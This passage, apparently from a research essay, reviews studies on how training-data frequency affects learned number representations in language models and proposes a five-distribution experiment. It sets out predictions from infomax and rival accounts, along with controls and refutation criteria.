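When Zhu and colleagues used the models' vectors to predict people's choices between gambles, the training distribution made little difference. In the larger of two datasets, the vectors explained 70.8% of the variance after training on a skewed distribution, 69.3% after training on an even one, and 21.0% with no training. Judged by this measure alone, learning arithmetic mattered and number frequency hardly did.

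Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed how often countries appear in training text. They trained models with 163 million parameters on web text plus a small share of solved comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. In each part of the data, mentions of countries were either skewed, as in ordinary text, or roughly equal. Early in training, models trained on skewed web text tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. This tendency was much weaker when mentions were equal in the web text. When mentions were equal in both parts, it nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison soonest.

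In the skewed runs, the preference peaked at about step 200 and had largely faded by step 1,000. Some of it remained, since late in training the models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more common one. Learning dynamics predict a frequency effect that is strong early and weak later, but Chan and colleagues measured answers, not distances between vectors. They also point out that they equalised mentions by selecting different text, which may have changed the subject matter.

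Two experiments with numbers used more extreme changes or narrower ranges. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models on single-digit arithmetic without any zeros, then tested them on problems that contain zero. This tests generalisation to a number absent from training, not the spacing of numbers. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) trained agents to send each other messages about the numbers 1 to 5. One training set had 700 examples of each number. The others had between 100 and 700 examples of each, with either the large or the small numbers more common. The complexity of the messages had no clear relation to frequency. Accuracy was lowest when large numbers were rare, but the skewed sets had less than half as many examples in total as the even one, and five numbers are too few to establish the shape of a scale.

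### Five distributions in otherwise identical text

Fu and colleagues kept the overall frequencies of numbers and scrambled their contexts. A test of efficient coding needs to keep the contexts fixed and change the frequencies instead.

One test would be to train identical small language models on five sets of text that differ in how often each number appears. The researcher first collects short passages of web text that each contain exactly one number from 1 to 999. The Llama 3 tokeniser, which Fu and colleagues used, gives each of these numbers a single token. The researcher then discards passages at random, at a rate that depends on the number s, until the frequency of s is proportional to s^−α. Four sets use α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the fifth uses α = −1, which makes larger numbers more frequent. All five sets contain equally many numbers and the same additional text without numbers.

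Discarding passages is wasteful but feasible. If the original frequencies follow a smooth power law with an exponent of 0.77, about 28% of the passages can be kept for the even set and 14% for the reversed one. Real text would yield fewer, because some numbers are rarer than the smooth curve implies.

This procedure also deals with most of the co-occurrence problem. The words around 700 remain a random sample of the words that surrounded it before, so the probability of each word given 700 stays the same. A surrounding word's overall frequency may change, but this shifts its association with every number by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so the differences between the numbers' associations stay the same.

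Under infomax with equal noise, the distance between the vectors for s and s + 1 should fall as s^−α.

| α | Predicted scale | Step near 10 compared with step near 100 | Distance from 10 to 100 compared with 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (reversed) | Square | One-tenth | 100 times |
| 0 | Linear | Equal | 10 times |
| 0.5 | Square root | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 10 times | Equal |
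| 1.5 | More compressed than logarithmic | 32 times | 0.32 times |

In ordinary text, small numbers are also more common, so a preference for small numbers looks the same as a preference for common numbers. The reversed set matters most because the two preferences predict opposite patterns there.

### Predictions of the rival accounts

Let γ be the measured exponent, so that steps fall as s^−γ. Each account then predicts a relation between γ and α.

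| Account | Predicted γ | γ in the reversed set | γ at α = 1.5 | What else should change γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | α | −1 | 1.5 | Nothing, if capacity is limited and noise is equal |
| Lowest squared error | α/3 | −0.33 | 0.5 | Nothing, under the same conditions |
| Lowest relative error, fixed number of levels | (2 + α)/3 | 0.33 | 1.17 | Nothing, under the same conditions |
| Co-occurrence | The same at every α | No change | No change | Different words around each number |
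| Learning dynamics | Near α early, moving towards 0 | From −1 towards 0 | From 1.5 towards 0 | Longer training |
| Task demands | The same at every α | No change | No change | A different loss |
| Architecture or tokenisation | The same at every α | No change | No change | A different network or tokeniser |

The slope of a graph of γ against α shows the effect of frequency, and its height at α = 0 shows the compression that remains when all numbers are equally common. A single measurement cannot separate the two. Infomax and the relative-error account both predict a logarithm at α = 1, but they predict opposite signs in the reversed set.

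The row for co-occurrence follows from the idealised embedding theory of Karkada and colleagues, which divides out the frequencies of individual words. A constant γ would fit that theory, but it would also fit task demands or a fixed effect of the architecture. To test co-occurrence, the researcher could take the set in which all numbers are equally common and replace every number s with 1,000 − s, so that passages that mentioned 7 would mention 993. Every frequency would stay the same, but each number would appear in the contexts of the number it replaced. If contexts produce the compression, it should move to the large numbers. Infomax predicts even steps before and after the replacement.

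Task demands are harder to isolate, because common numbers carry more weight in the total loss. One test would train on the set with α = 1.5 but weight the loss on each passage by the inverse of its number's frequency. On average, the model's weights would then change as if all numbers were equally common. If γ falls to its value in the even set, frequency was acting through the loss. That would rule out an effect of mere exposure, but it would not be evidence against infomax, which also weights each value by its frequency. A further test would keep the text and the weighting the same but change which errors are penalized most, for instance by adding a penalty for the relative size of an error.

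### Controls

Language models start with random token vectors, which are all about equally far apart. An untrained network would therefore have a γ of about 0, the same value that infomax predicts for equally common numbers. Equal steps count as a linear scale only if the numbers also lie in order, so that 40 is further from 42 than from 41. Applying the method to untrained networks shows how much order and compression it finds when the network has learned nothing.

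The number of runs matters because training can produce different representations from the same data. When Fu and colleagues trained models on three-digit addition, the results depended on the optimiser (the method for updating the weights) and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. With one optimiser, the model learned to solve new problems under one seed but not the other. Testolin and colleagues used ten runs in their vision experiments, and ten would be a reasonable minimum for each distribution here.

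Tokenisation needs a separate test because the way numbers are written can shape how a model represents them. Fu and colleagues found that models trained on addition in base 10 could distinguish numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while in base 15 the divisors were 3, 5 and 15. Repeating the five runs with a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits would show whether γ depends on tokenisation.

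Relative frequency is also confounded with total exposure. If each training set contains 10 million numbers, 999 occurs about 10,000 times in the even set but about 124 times at α = 1.5. Its vector may be imprecise at α = 1.5 only because the model has seen too few examples to learn it well. The researcher should therefore compare the models after equal training and again after equal exposure to 999, which requires training the α = 1.5 model about 80 times as long. With this extra training, γ should stay at 1.5 under infomax but shrink under the simplest account of learning dynamics.

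The experiment should also vary capacity, as D'Amato and colleagues did in their image networks. In a language model, a narrow layer with adjustable width and added noise could limit capacity. Under infomax, γ should approach α as capacity decreases.

The researcher cannot assume that noise in the rest of the network is the same for every number, because variation across sentences shrinks as numbers grow. Cacioli found this pattern three to five times stronger along the main direction of magnitude than in other directions, so an average over all directions would hide most of it. The researcher should measure noise along the number curve and divide each step by that noise before comparing the result with infomax.

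The choice of test numbers can also favour one answer. Values spaced evenly from 1 to 999 fall mostly above 100, while logarithmically spaced values give each tenfold range equal weight. A result that holds for only one set is not reliable. For both sets, distances should be measured between neighbouring whole numbers, because curvature distorts longer distances.

Even if a model represented 700 and 701 identically, their average vectors would differ slightly because each average comes from a limited number of sentences. This sampling error makes steps between large numbers look too long and pulls γ towards 0. To correct for it, the researcher can split the sentences into two halves, calculate the difference between the two vectors in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average, leaving an estimate of the squared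 step. Vectors also carry information about final digits, which change from 700 to 701 just as they do from 10 to 11, so the analysis has to separate the part of each step that reflects the final digit from the part that reflects size.

Finally, the model's answers have to depend on the scale. Replacing the vector for 40 with the average vector for 50 should make the model answer questions about 40 as if they were about 50. Adding a fixed amount of noise along the curve should make it confuse numbers over a range that grows as s^γ. If neither intervention affects the answers, the spacing may be real, but it does not limit how well the model discriminates between numbers.

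### Results that would refute the account or narrow it

The clearest refutation would be finding the same γ across all five distributions, in networks that have limited capacity and are shown to use the number scale. Frequency would then have no influence on spacing where, under efficient coding, it should matter most. If small numbers still had the larger steps in a reversed set, that would also refute infomax, but not every version of efficient coding, because minimising relative error predicts this result.

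A slope other than 1 would rule out infomax with the assumed capacity limit, but not the whole account, because other objectives predict shallower slopes. A slope of 0.6, for example, corresponds to q = 1.2 in the relation J(s) ∝ p(s)^q. Estimating q from three of the distributions and using it to predict γ in the other two would prevent q from being adjusted to fit any result. If those predictions fail, changing the objective within this family cannot account for the results.

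If γ followed α early in training but the relationship later faded, frequency would affect the encoding only while learning was incomplete. If γ followed α only in narrow or noisy networks, the theory would apply to those networks but perhaps not to large language models. If γ were well above 0 even when all numbers were equally common, something besides frequency would also be compressing the scale. Swapping the contexts in which the numbers appear would show whether the surrounding words are responsible.

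Neither outcome would apply directly to animals. A network with no effective capacity limit could be unaffected by input frequencies even if a brain, which has such a limit, adapted to them. A network that followed α exactly would show that input frequencies can produce a logarithmic scale, but an animal's scale could still have another cause.
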